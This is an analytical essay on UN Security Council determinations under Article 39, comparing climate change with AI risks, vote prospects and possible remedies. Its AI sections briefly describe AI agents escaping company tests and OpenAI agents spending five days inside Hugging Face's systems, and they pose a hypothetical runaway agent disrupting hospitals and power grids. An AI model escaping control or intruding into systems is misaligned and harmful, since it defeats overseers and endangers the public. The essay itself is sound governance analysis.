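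The permanent members' interests explain much, but not all, of why the Council never made a determination on climate change. It made none on AIDS either, although no permanent member stood to lose much from one. Nor do high emissions always produce opposition. The United States, the largest emitter in history, threatened to veto the 2020 climate draft but co-sponsored its successor in 2021. Each government's position depended on how much it thought the text would harm its interests.

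The comparison doesn't show whether the permanent members' interests or the lack of a remedy prevented a determination. The two are linked because slowing climate change means cutting emissions, which would be expensive for China, Russia and the United States. No case shows whether they would still object if the Council had a cheap and effective remedy. AIDS comes closest, because the permanent members had little at stake and the Council could offer only modest help. This suggests that a poor remedy may be enough to prevent a determination, but AIDS was also a slow emergency, which could be the reason instead.

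### Whether the Council could lawfully make the finding

The legal case for a determination is fairly strong. The Canadian lawyer Christopher Penny set it out in *Climate Change and the Security Council*, a working paper he wrote soon after the Kyoto Protocol came into force in 2005. He begins by noting that the Charter contains no criteria for a threat to the peace, so the term's meaning has developed through what the Council does and what other states accept.

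In Penny's account, the Council first found threats to the peace mainly in conflicts between states, then in civil wars, and in the 1990s in humanitarian disasters inside a single country. It usually justified these later findings by pointing to effects abroad, especially refugees. After 2001 it declared terrorism in general a threat, without limiting the finding to a particular place or time. Penny thinks a determination on climate change would fit this record, because climate change is likely to drive people across borders and could make entire countries disappear.

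His weakest examples stretch the meaning of "threat to the peace" furthest. He admits that it was hard to see the military coup in Haiti in the early 1990s as a threat to *international* peace. A critic could argue that a few dubious findings don't justify another, but states largely accepted these findings.

Nevitt also argues from sovereignty. The UN rests on the equal sovereignty of its members, and he cites research suggesting that Kiribati, the Maldives, the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu may be uninhabitable by mid-century. He argues that the Council would damage its own legitimacy if it stood by while member states disappeared. The argument is politically persuasive but has a legal gap, because sovereign equality governs how states treat one another, and rising seas are not in themselves an act by a state. It works better if other states' emissions count as the way they treat the islands.

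Lawyers have opposed giving the Security Council a role in environmental security since the idea was first proposed. Ash Murphy (2019) cites a 1992 article by C. Tinker that called environmental security "Not a Matter for the Security Council". Opponents usually argue that the Charter assigns such matters to other UN bodies, a weak argument that objectors also made in 2007.

A better objection is that Council action would bypass state consent. Governments negotiated the climate treaties on the understanding that each would be bound only by what it accepted, and under the 2015 Paris Agreement each country sets its own target. Under Chapter VII, the Council can bind states without their consent, and Article 103 of the Charter makes those duties override conflicting obligations under other treaties. Gary Wilson, in *Climate Change as a ‘Threat to the Peace’*, sees this as an attraction, since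 a treaty can't bind a state that refuses to join and is hard to enforce against one that has. But a government that negotiated hard over its climate commitments sees it as a way to take back what it won.

The dispute is sharpest over the Council's power to make general law, as it did in resolutions 1373 and 1540 on terrorism and weapons. Penny notes that 1373 drew on a 1999 treaty against terrorist financing that only four states had ratified before the Council acted. Nevitt reports that some scholars still think the Council exceeded its powers in these resolutions. Even Nevitt advises against doing the same for climate change, arguing that forcing countries to meet targets under the Paris Agreement would go beyond what they agreed to.

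These last two objections concern what the Council might order after a determination, and don't show that the determination itself would be unlawful. The Ebola resolution, for example, made a determination but imposed no duties. A government may reasonably fear that a determination will lead to duties later, but that is a political judgement about the Council's members, which the Charter doesn't settle.

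### What could follow a determination

*Climate Change and the UN Security Council* (Scott and Ku 2018) collects studies of several possible tools, including sanctions, a court, peace missions and general legislation. Each has a serious defect when used against climate change.

Sanctions pressure someone to stop doing something. Wilson observes that people widely regard them as punishment, which makes them awkward when no state intends the harm. Nevitt would confine them to reckless behaviour. His examples are Saudi Arabia, whose state oil company Aramco accounted for 4.38 per cent of worldwide emissions between 1965 and 2017, and Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro, which failed to protect the Amazon. Neither country has a veto, unlike the two largest emitters. Sanctioning Aramco might not reduce emissions much, because other producers could sell more oil.

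Duties to cut emissions would at least address the cause. In Penny's scheme, the Council would require states to pass laws reducing greenhouse gases and would create an Environmental Security Committee to supervise compliance. Governments would report regularly to the committee, which could help poorer states comply and, if the Council allowed it, send inspectors. The Council could set lighter duties for countries that had contributed less to the problem, in line with the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

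Penny also answers the objection that one country's emissions are hard to trace to another country's flood. Resolution 1373 obliged every state to act against terrorist financing because such financing was dangerous in general. It did not require proof that money raised in a particular state had paid for a particular attack, and the Council could treat emissions the same way.

The analogy works legally but is politically weak. Rules against terrorist financing required little change from most governments and protected them from a shared enemy. Obligations to limit emissions would affect power stations, farms and car factories, including those of the permanent members, which would have to vote for the obligations or at least abstain. Penny did not advocate adopting such measures immediately, writing that without wider acceptance by states they would be "premature and likely ineffective".

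A court would run into the same problem. Scott considers a tribunal like those the Council created for Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The Council would first have to make a determination. She asks what the crime would be, whether prosecutors would have to prove intent, and whether anyone could be tried for conduct that was legal at the time. She thinks a commission to compensate people whom governments had failed to protect might be more useful. She thinks the most likely obstacle is that all the permanent members would have to accept it.

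Peacekeepers are the easiest tool to use, because the Council already uses them. Wilson reports that eight of the ten largest peacekeeping deployments were in places highly exposed to climate change. Soldiers can't end a drought, but they can escort food convoys and keep herders and farmers apart. A determination about climate change would add little, since the Council can send a mission because of the conflict alone. Wilson dismisses military enforcement as largely irrelevant.

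Conca, Thwaites and Lee (2017) conclude that the Council, as it now works, is poorly suited to many of the roles people have proposed for it. They see more promise in forward-looking initiatives that the affected states support. Some of these would not need a determination. Nevitt suggests that the Marshall Islands could use Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers peaceful settlement, to ask the Council to investigate the loss of its territory. The Council could then call on other states to send money and experts or to take in islanders, though such calls would not be binding.

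### What small island states would gain

Nevitt sees "rhetorical value" in the Council declaring climate change a threat to the peace, even if it did nothing more. The declaration would put the subject firmly on the agenda, test whether other states accepted the Council's role and prepare the way for later measures. It would also make it harder for a government to say that island states were exaggerating the danger.

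But a declaration wouldn't itself protect island states from rising seas. Ebola called for months of medical help, while these states need decades of finance, much lower emissions and, in the worst case, somewhere else to live. Nevitt himself warns that a finding could lead to paralysis if the Council failed to define the effects of climate change precisely. The islands need money more than a declaration, so Nevitt's later work (2024) sensibly pairs a role for the Council with the climate convention's mechanism for loss and damage, which deals with harm that countries can no longer avoid.

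The islands' own requests have mostly been practical. At an open debate on rising seas in February 2023, the Maldives warned that it could be uninhabitable by 2050 and asked the Council to monitor how close the planet was to dangerous environmental limits. Micronesia, Nauru, Palau and Papua New Guinea were among the states that again asked for a special representative on climate and security. *The Role of the UN Security Council in Addressing and Providing Responses* (Nesi and Fornalé, 2026), a study of the speeches, found that states mainly wanted the Council to share knowledge and raise awareness.

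In 2007 the islands raised in the Council the question of whether a submerged country legally survives as a state. They have since made progress on it in the General Assembly. In May 2026 the Assembly affirmed that small island states continue to exist as states despite rising seas, according to Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026). The resolution is not binding, but it addresses that question more directly than a finding about threats to the peace would.

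### Securitisation and the fear of exceptional measures

Securitisation theory, which the Copenhagen School developed in the 1990s, offers one possible explanation for why anyone would resist a bare determination even if it would change little. According to the theory, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts the claim. The audience then tolerates measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy, suspended rules or the use of force. Nesi and Fornalé describe "security" as a word that stirs powerful emotions and that politicians have long used to justify such measures.

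Securitisation theory fits the Council unusually well because Article 39 sets out a legal procedure for moving from alarming language to exceptional powers, a step that is informal in most settings. In *Climate Change at the UN Security Council*, Ash Murphy (2025) uses the theory to examine the power relations that determine when the Council takes that step.

The objections of Russia, India and China can be read as objections to different exceptional measures. Russia feared intervention. It could veto new Council measures, but it couldn't control how other governments used a finding the Council had already made. In 2003 the United States and Britain cited earlier Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq, despite Russian opposition. Any government could cite a general determination about the climate against almost any country.

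India, which has no veto, has more reason to worry about the Council itself. As Penny points out, Resolution 1373 stays in force until the Council ends it. If the Council imposed climate duties in the same form, a single permanent member could keep them in place by vetoing their repeal. Decisions would also move from the climate talks, where India can hold them up, to the Council, where it usually has no seat.

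China could veto such duties, so its concern is probably more about principle and precedent. In an emergency, people tend to ask who can act now before they ask who caused the problem. Treating climate change as an emergency would therefore weaken common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle that China accused the sponsors of ignoring in 2021.

Securitisation could also harm small island states. Frédéric Mègret and Benoît Mayer, whom Nesi and Fornalé quote, warn that treating displaced people as a threat to peace does not mean caring about their rights. It could serve "a Western agenda of containing migrants in developing countries". Governments could use an argument first made about the danger to islanders to justify keeping them out.

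The theory explains what the objectors might fear, but it can't show that they were sincere. Russia exports oil and gas, and a government that cared only about those sales could have given the same speech about intervention. Russia also voted for the resolutions on terrorism and Ebola, so it does not oppose all securitisation. The 2021 draft contained no exceptional measures, so Russia was objecting to a possible later step.

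### Whether the 2025 advisory opinion names a culprit

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change and what follows if they fail. The General Assembly had requested it after a campaign led by Vanuatu and other Pacific states. Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one was unanimous and bears directly on the claim that no particular actor is responsible for climate change.

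In the text that the United Nations published, the judges acknowledge that no single state's activities produce the gases in the atmosphere and that the damage comes from all emissions together. They nevertheless find that the ordinary rules of state responsibility apply. Their reasoning has several steps:

- The wrongful act is a state's failure to meet its duties to protect the climate. Emitting greenhouse gases is not wrongful in itself.
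- A state can breach those duties by failing to regulate private companies with proper care, so it can't escape responsibility because a company owns the power station. Subsidies for fossil fuels and licences to explore for them may also be wrongful.
- Scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present.
- An injured state may pursue any responsible state separately, without bringing a claim against all the others.
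- To obtain compensation, it must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its own damage. The judges call this link "more tenuous" than in cases of local pollution, but not impossible to prove.

This makes climate change less agentless in one sense, because a government can no longer argue convincingly that no one is responsible when everyone emits. But the judges' standard is due diligence, which requires a state to take the measures within its power. A state can fail to do so through carelessness, without intending the harm, and in that sense climate change is still an agentless threat. The judges also declined to say which states had broken the law and left that to be decided case by case.

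The opinion matters less for Article 39 than it might seem. The Council can find a threat to the peace without identifying a wrongdoer, as it did in the Ebola resolution, and nobody asked the judges whether climate change is such a threat. The opinion would be more useful at the next stage, when the Council decides whom to address and what to demand. It also weakens the objection based on state consent. According to the judges, the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate is part of customary law and binds even states outside the climate treaties. They also held that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, so any state may complain of a breach. If the Council ordered states to respect that duty, it could say it was enforcing existing law, but setting an emissions target for each country would still create a new obligation.

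The opinion may have made a determination politically less likely, because permanent members would now have to consider whether it might support a claim against them. While responsibility was vague, they could treat a determination as a description of the climate that blamed no state.

Governments reacted in much this way when the General Assembly endorsed the opinion on 20 May 2026, by 141 votes to 8 with 28 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against, according to SDG News' *Climate Governance Is Expanding* (2026), and Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* (2026) reports that American diplomats had tried to stop the resolution. Earlier drafts had provided for a stronger follow-up. In the final text, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on gaps in international climate efforts, to be written "without implying any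 determination of responsibility".

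## Whether an AI risk could receive a determination

The International Court of Justice did not say which states had broken the law on climate change, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the agents involved in the AI incidents of summer 2026 were theirs. AI differs from climate change in other ways that matter under Article 39, but only some would help a government that wanted a determination.

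### AI and climate change compared

The comparison with climate change depends on which danger from AI a government has in mind, because someone is to blame for misuse, while nobody intends the harm caused by a loss of control.

| | Climate change | Loss of control of AI | Misuse of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Almost every country | A few developers, mainly American and Chinese | Anyone with access to a capable model |
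| Intent | None | None | Deliberate |
| Timing | Gradual, with much of the harm decades away | Incidents have dates, but the worst harm is a forecast | Attacks have dates, but the worst harm is a forecast |
| Evidence of a link to conflict | Limited but well studied | Almost none so far | Some, mostly from current wars |
| Main rival forum | The climate convention | The Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The Global Dialogue and arms control talks |
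| Possible remedy | Changing whole economies | Stopping or restricting particular systems | Criminal laws, sanctions and safeguards in models |
| Permanent members with most to lose | China, Russia and the United States | China and the United States | Few, if the text covers only non-state groups |

Few companies can afford to train frontier AI, and their governments know who they are. Users are much harder to identify. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and alter, and nobody can recall those copies. If an agent escapes from a company's test, only a few companies could be responsible, but a terrorist group could run a published model almost anywhere.

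An AI incident can also be dated more precisely than climate change, which helps the case for a determination. Hugging Face, for example, could identify the five days when OpenAI's agents were inside its systems. But Article 39 requires an existing threat, and a break-in that the company has already stopped is no longer one. A reluctant government could argue that the only remaining danger is another incident, which is a forecast.

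A loss of control over an AI system is an agentless threat in the same sense as climate change, since people build the system but don't want the result. It could be even harder to attribute than climate change, for which scientists can calculate each country's emissions. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) says that UN advisers have considered systems that nobody could attribute to any person, company or state.

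There is less evidence linking loss of control over AI to armed conflict than there is for climate change. The summer's incidents show how agents can behave, but no publicly known case shows a runaway system bringing two states closer to war, and there is no equivalent of the 2019 expert study on climate and armed conflict. A government that found the climate evidence too weak for a determination could consistently say the same about AI.

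The objection that the Council is the wrong forum is legally weaker for AI than for climate change, because AI has no worldwide treaty comparable to the climate convention. But the political objection is growing. According to the Stimson Center, Russia's delegate argued in September 2025 that Council work on AI would duplicate other UN processes. The General Assembly had more such processes planned, and Bruun and colleagues report that it agreed to hold informal exchanges on AI and peace in 2026.

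None of these bodies could easily handle an emergency. The Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and will next meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Its chairs are expected to work towards "common understandings". If a dangerous system escaped in December 2026, the Security Council could meet the same day, months before the Global Dialogue's next session.

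### Someone to address, or someone with a veto

A determination on climate change would concern almost every government, whereas one on a loss of control of an AI system could lead to requests to two governments and a handful of companies. The Council could ask them to shut down the system, share technical records or warn other countries, all of which would cost far less than replacing a country's power stations.

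The Council would also have grounds to address the company's home government without accusing it of an attack. In General Assembly talks on cybersecurity, states agreed that they should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with computers. The norm is voluntary, but the United States and China have both accepted it.

Negotiating with the companies themselves would be harder. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes that organisations like the UN are "often ill-suited to" the direct participation of private companies, and often vehemently oppose it. But the Council can order measures against companies without their participation, as it did when it froze the assets of North Korean trading firms.

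The argument against expecting a determination is that the people it would need to address live in countries with a veto. Russia vetoed the 2021 climate draft even though it named no country. The fewer sources a danger has, the more a determination would seem like an accusation, and with frontier AI the accused would be the United States or China. Blame for COVID-19 divided those two governments for months over a text that imposed nothing on either of them.

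Given governments' current positions, the veto matters more. The United States has said in the Council that it will not accept global governance of AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are American. But the concentration of AI development also means that fewer governments would have to change their minds. On climate change, Russia, India and the oil exporters each had their own reasons to object. If the United States and China agreed that a particular AI system was dangerous, few other countries would lose much by agreeing with them. Their narrow deal on AI incidents suggests that this could happen after a serious accident, though promising to warn each other commits them to much less than accepting a Council decision would.

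### What has been written about AI and Article 39

Researchers have written little about what would make a danger from AI a threat to the peace. Security Council Report's study gives the fullest legal account. It starts from the view that the Charter's rules concern effects, whatever technology produces them. The International Court of Justice took this approach in 1996 when it said that the rules on force apply "to any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". On this reading, the Council would not need a special theory of AI and would consider how a system affected peace between states.

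The study also covers what the Council could do after a determination. Article 41 lets it order the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", and the lawyer Nils Melzer's 2011 work on cyberwarfare supports applying this to digital networks. The Council could probably order states to cut off the computers hosting a runaway system. Article 42 is less clear, because it refers to action by air, sea or land forces.

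Security Council Report calls determinations "fundamentally political rather than strictly legal". The Council therefore has a lot of freedom in making them, and a convincing legal argument about AI would not oblige any member to vote for one.

*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists five gaps in the Council's work on AI, including the uncertainty about Article 39 and the lack of regular technical advice. It recommends clarifying both the article and the measures that follow a determination. The paper covers conflicts in which people use AI for targeting, disinformation or cyberattacks, but the questions are harder for a system that nobody is using as a weapon.

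Other writers want a treaty that would not depend on Article 39. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty against building AI far more capable than people. Its parties would recognise that developing such a system "anywhere on earth, would be a threat to all Parties". They could take "Protective Actions", which the treaty's executive council would review. Appealing to the Security Council is only one of their options.

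The draft cites Chapter VII as a precedent for codifying such actions, but the precedent is imperfect. Under Chapter VII the Council decides on behalf of all UN members, whereas this treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Its parties would still need the Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence to use force against a country that had refused to join.

Clearer criteria could help the Council recognise an AI emergency. Its record on Ebola and climate change suggests four questions, though nobody has formally proposed this list:

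- Is the system causing serious harm in more than one state?
- Could the harm lead to violence, for example because a government mistakes it for an attack?
- Are the affected governments unable to stop it by themselves?
- Is there something useful that the Council can ask for?

For Ebola the answer to all four was yes. For the Hugging Face break-in it was no, or at best doubtful.

Such criteria also lack technical groundwork. Bengio asked the Council in September 2026 for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman wanted fast and accurate systems for classifying incidents and secure channels for warning governments. Without these, diplomats might spend the first days of an emergency arguing over what had happened.

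The drafters of the Charter had good reason to reject lists of dangers, because an unlisted danger looks less serious. A permanent member could also cite an unmet criterion to excuse its veto. Publishing criteria as advice would be safer than adopting them as a rule. The Secretary-General could use them to decide when to bring an incident to the Council under Article 99, and the Council could still ignore them.

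### Three texts the Council might vote on

No government has said how it would vote on a determination about AI, so any prediction is an inference from speeches on related questions. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1989, which leaves China, Russia and the United States as the permanent members likely to use one. If those three abstained, a text could pass with the votes of Britain, France and seven of the ten elected members.

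Those seven votes are hard to predict because five elected members leave the Council at the end of 2026, including Denmark and Greece, two of the four countries behind the December 2025 statement on AI.

In the table below, the second column gives recorded positions and the last three are inference.

| Permanent member | Recorded position | Frontier AI in general | A named incident | Biological weapons made with AI |
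|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects global governance of AI and a pause in development | Veto | Depends on whose system it is and whether the text blames anyone | Support, if developers get no new duties |
| China | Wants shared governance and attention to terrorist misuse | Veto or abstention | Depends on whose system it is | Support |
| Russia | Doubts that AI as a general theme belongs in the Council | Veto | Abstention, or a demand for proof | Probably support, after a dispute over wording |
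| United Kingdom | Wants global safety standards, through the G20 | Abstention | Support | Support |
| France | Considers the risk serious enough for the Council | Abstention or support | Support | Support |

If the Council determined that "the development of frontier artificial intelligence constitutes a threat to international peace and security", the nearest precedents would be its findings on terrorism and on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which also named no place. But most governments want more AI, whereas none defends terrorism. The determination would also cover frontier AI development for medical research. And as models improved, it would apply to different systems every few months.

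A general text would also be vague about the danger. The Stimson Center noted that delegates in September 2025 raised so many different problems with AI that the Council needed to decide which of them concerned it.

The Security Council would likely require every state to license AI developers, much as resolution 1373 required every state to act against terrorist financing. Inspectors would need a way to check compliance, and governments haven't agreed on one.

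The United States would almost certainly veto the text, since it would do almost exactly what Kratsios told the Council his government would not accept. Britain would probably hesitate too. According to Shang and Tan, Miliband said that people will get the great benefits of AI only with proper regulation, and a government that expects great benefits is unlikely to call the whole technology a threat. It is also doubtful that the text would get the nine votes it needs, because many developing countries worry more about being left out of AI than about its dangers. A narrower text on loss of control would be easier to defend, but it would rest mainly on a forecast.

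In a hypothetical incident, AI agents escape from a company's test and copy themselves onto government and hospital computers in four neighbouring countries. Hospitals lose their records, the electricity fails in two capitals, and one government accuses another of an attack. The Council could reuse its Ebola wording and determine that "the unprecedented extent" of the spread in that region constitutes a threat to the peace.

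This text fits past practice well. The harm is happening now, in a known place, and it could plausibly lead to violence. The affected governments would probably ask for help, as the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone did. The Council would have useful requests to make:

- The developer could explain how the system works and how to stop it.
- Companies that rent out computing power could cut it off.
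- Other states could send specialists.
- The governments in dispute could agree not to retaliate while experts investigated.

The UN already has a directory of national contacts for serious computer incidents, set up through the General Assembly. By January 2026, 121 states had joined it.

States' recorded positions give some reason to expect nine votes. Singapore told the Council in September 2025 that it could help coordinate responses to situations "turbo-charged and catalysed by AI". Brazil has warned against treating AI too much as a security issue, but wants the Council to be ready for incidents. It has also accepted a role for the Council in "specific cyber incidents that have tangible impacts on peace and security". The two countries may not be on the Council when an incident happens, but each represents a group of states whose support a sponsor would need.

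Whether a permanent member vetoed the text would depend on whose system had escaped. Britain and the United States blamed Russian military intelligence for an October 2019 cyberattack on many institutions in Georgia. In March 2020 they and Estonia raised the attack in the Council, in closed consultations under "any other business", and the Council adopted nothing. Russia has since argued that until states can reliably establish who is behind an attack, Council discussions of the subject "may turn into another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations".

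The Security Council may find it easier to respond to an AI accident than to an attack. The home government of the company responsible could present itself as another victim, as long as the resolution did not discuss how the company had tested its agents. The Ebola resolution assigned no blame, and the COVID-19 resolution passed after China and the United States had dropped their dispute over blame. The sponsors of an AI resolution would probably also have to leave out the cause, so they would get emergency help but no commitment to prevent another accident.

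The Council could also determine that "the use of artificial intelligence by non-State actors to develop biological weapons" is a threat to the peace. This would add little to resolution 1540. In September 2025 Morocco suggested a similar approach for AI capabilities held by armed groups and terrorists. China asked the Council to give due priority to the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. Amodei described his proposed ban on biological weapons made with AI as a narrow agreement all countries could support.

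The American position is also more favourable on AI than on climate change. In September 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system for verification.

The main risk is that negotiations would revive a quarrel over old accusations. In 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate its claims about American biological programmes in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for the proposal, and Britain, France and the United States voted against it. Russia might try to insert similar accusations into a text on AI, but it would have trouble explaining a veto that appeared to protect terrorists.

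This text has the best chance of the three, but it would also change the least. Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw the making of biological weapons by non-state groups, whatever tools they use, and its controls cover relevant technology on national control lists. A new resolution would matter only if it required governments to regulate the models themselves, for example by making developers test whether a model helps people design a pathogen. The United States would probably object again to such a requirement.

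### Lesser outcomes

A government that could not get a determination might settle for something weaker, most obviously a presidential statement. In October 2024 all fifteen Council members already agreed on one about the effects of scientific developments on peace and security. It was the first Council text specifically about technology, and in it the members promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically.

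The negotiations went much as they had on climate change in 2011. Earlier drafts apparently referred to expert advice and encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular conflicts, but members removed both passages. They also removed a reference to the need to "anticipate" the effects of science, leaving only a commitment to take them into account. A statement on AI would probably say that some uses "may" worsen existing threats. Even that would be harder to agree on now, because the United States has since turned against international oversight of AI.

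AI clauses in decisions on single countries are more realistic. Council members could ask a peacekeeping mission to watch for AI-generated falsehoods that incite violence, just as they asked the mission in South Sudan to assess the effects of climate change. Security Council Report and the Center on International Cooperation both recommend more work of this kind. But such clauses would do little about loss of control over AI, because the companies that build frontier AI are not in countries where the Council has missions. The climate clauses did little for Tuvalu for the same reason.

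Security Council Report suggests copying two other arrangements from the Council's work on climate change: an informal expert group and voluntary pledges by Council members. Neither needs a vote, so no member can block them. An expert group could at least make sure that diplomats had met the relevant scientists before an emergency.

In a serious case, the Council could call an incident "likely to endanger" international peace, as it did with COVID-19. It could also open an investigation under Article 34. Security Council Report notes that states could ask for such an investigation when they disagree about who carried out a cyber operation or what it did.

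Unlike a determination, an investigation would be subject to the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain from voting. If Australia and the United States were in dispute over an escaped American AI agent, the United States could not lawfully veto an investigation. This advantage may be small in practice, because permanent members have often ignored the rule or denied that they were parties to a dispute, and Australia would have to be willing to pursue a dispute with its closest ally.

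### Is climate change the wrong comparison?

One objection to reasoning from the climate record is that AI moves much faster and that people, including terrorists, can use it as a weapon in a way they can't use climate change. Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that AI can be "weaponized" and that cyberattacks using it can disrupt essential services within minutes, according to the United Nations. In November 2026 he added that AI can increase risks in the life sciences, Xinhua reported.

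The objection is right about misuse. For terrorists and biological weapons, resolution 1540 is the better comparison, and it suggests that the Council could make a determination fairly easily. The objection is less convincing for weapons held by powerful states. The Council has called the spread of nuclear weapons a threat to the peace, but never the permanent members' own arsenals. *Aware but Unwired* likewise predicts that permanent members will resist regulation of the military AI they are developing.

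The speed of a threat seems to help the Council agree when no permanent member feels accused. The Council adopted the Ebola resolution within days, but it took months to pass a weaker text on COVID-19, which also spread fast. Speed could also hinder the Council, because AI agents that act within minutes may finish before any ambassador receives instructions from home.

The risk of losing control of AI still resembles climate change in the most important respects. Nobody intends the harm, the activity that causes it is lawful and profitable, the worst consequences are forecasts, and the countries that would have to change their behaviour can veto a demand to do so.

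### Would waiting for an emergency be too late?

If the Council is likely to act only after a crisis like Ebola, it may act too late on AI. According to Security Council Report, the dangers of a new technology may become clear only after it is in wide use, when it is harder to contain. Enough beds and nurses can bring an epidemic back down, but people might not be able to recover from permanently losing control of an AI system. Reuters reported that the September 2026 briefing took place amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control.

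This is a serious argument against relying on the Council for prevention, but it is no reason to think the Council will act earlier. The island states made a similar argument about rising seas for almost two decades without obtaining a determination. In 2024, members removed the word "anticipate" from a text that would have said the Council should anticipate the effects of science.

One important exception is the Council's early action against nuclear terrorism in 2004. The danger was easy to imagine so soon after the attacks of 2001, the expected culprits were outsiders, and the permanent members already had strict controls on their own nuclear material. A preventive text on AI would have a better chance of adoption if it met similar conditions, for example by requiring precautions that American and Chinese companies already took.

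An emergency smaller than the final catastrophe could also persuade the Council. It acted on Ebola while the worst was still avoidable, and an AI accident that shut down hospitals for a week might have the same effect on governments. But a smaller accident may not come first, and the smaller incidents of 2026 led to a briefing but no text.

Governments can reduce the delay without a determination. They can agree on what counts as a serious incident, decide who must warn whom, and prepare a draft resolution with blanks for the name of the system and the countries affected. The American draft on Ebola moved quickly partly because the WHO had told diplomats how many people were ill and what kind of help to ask for. AI companies currently hold most of the equivalent information about AI.
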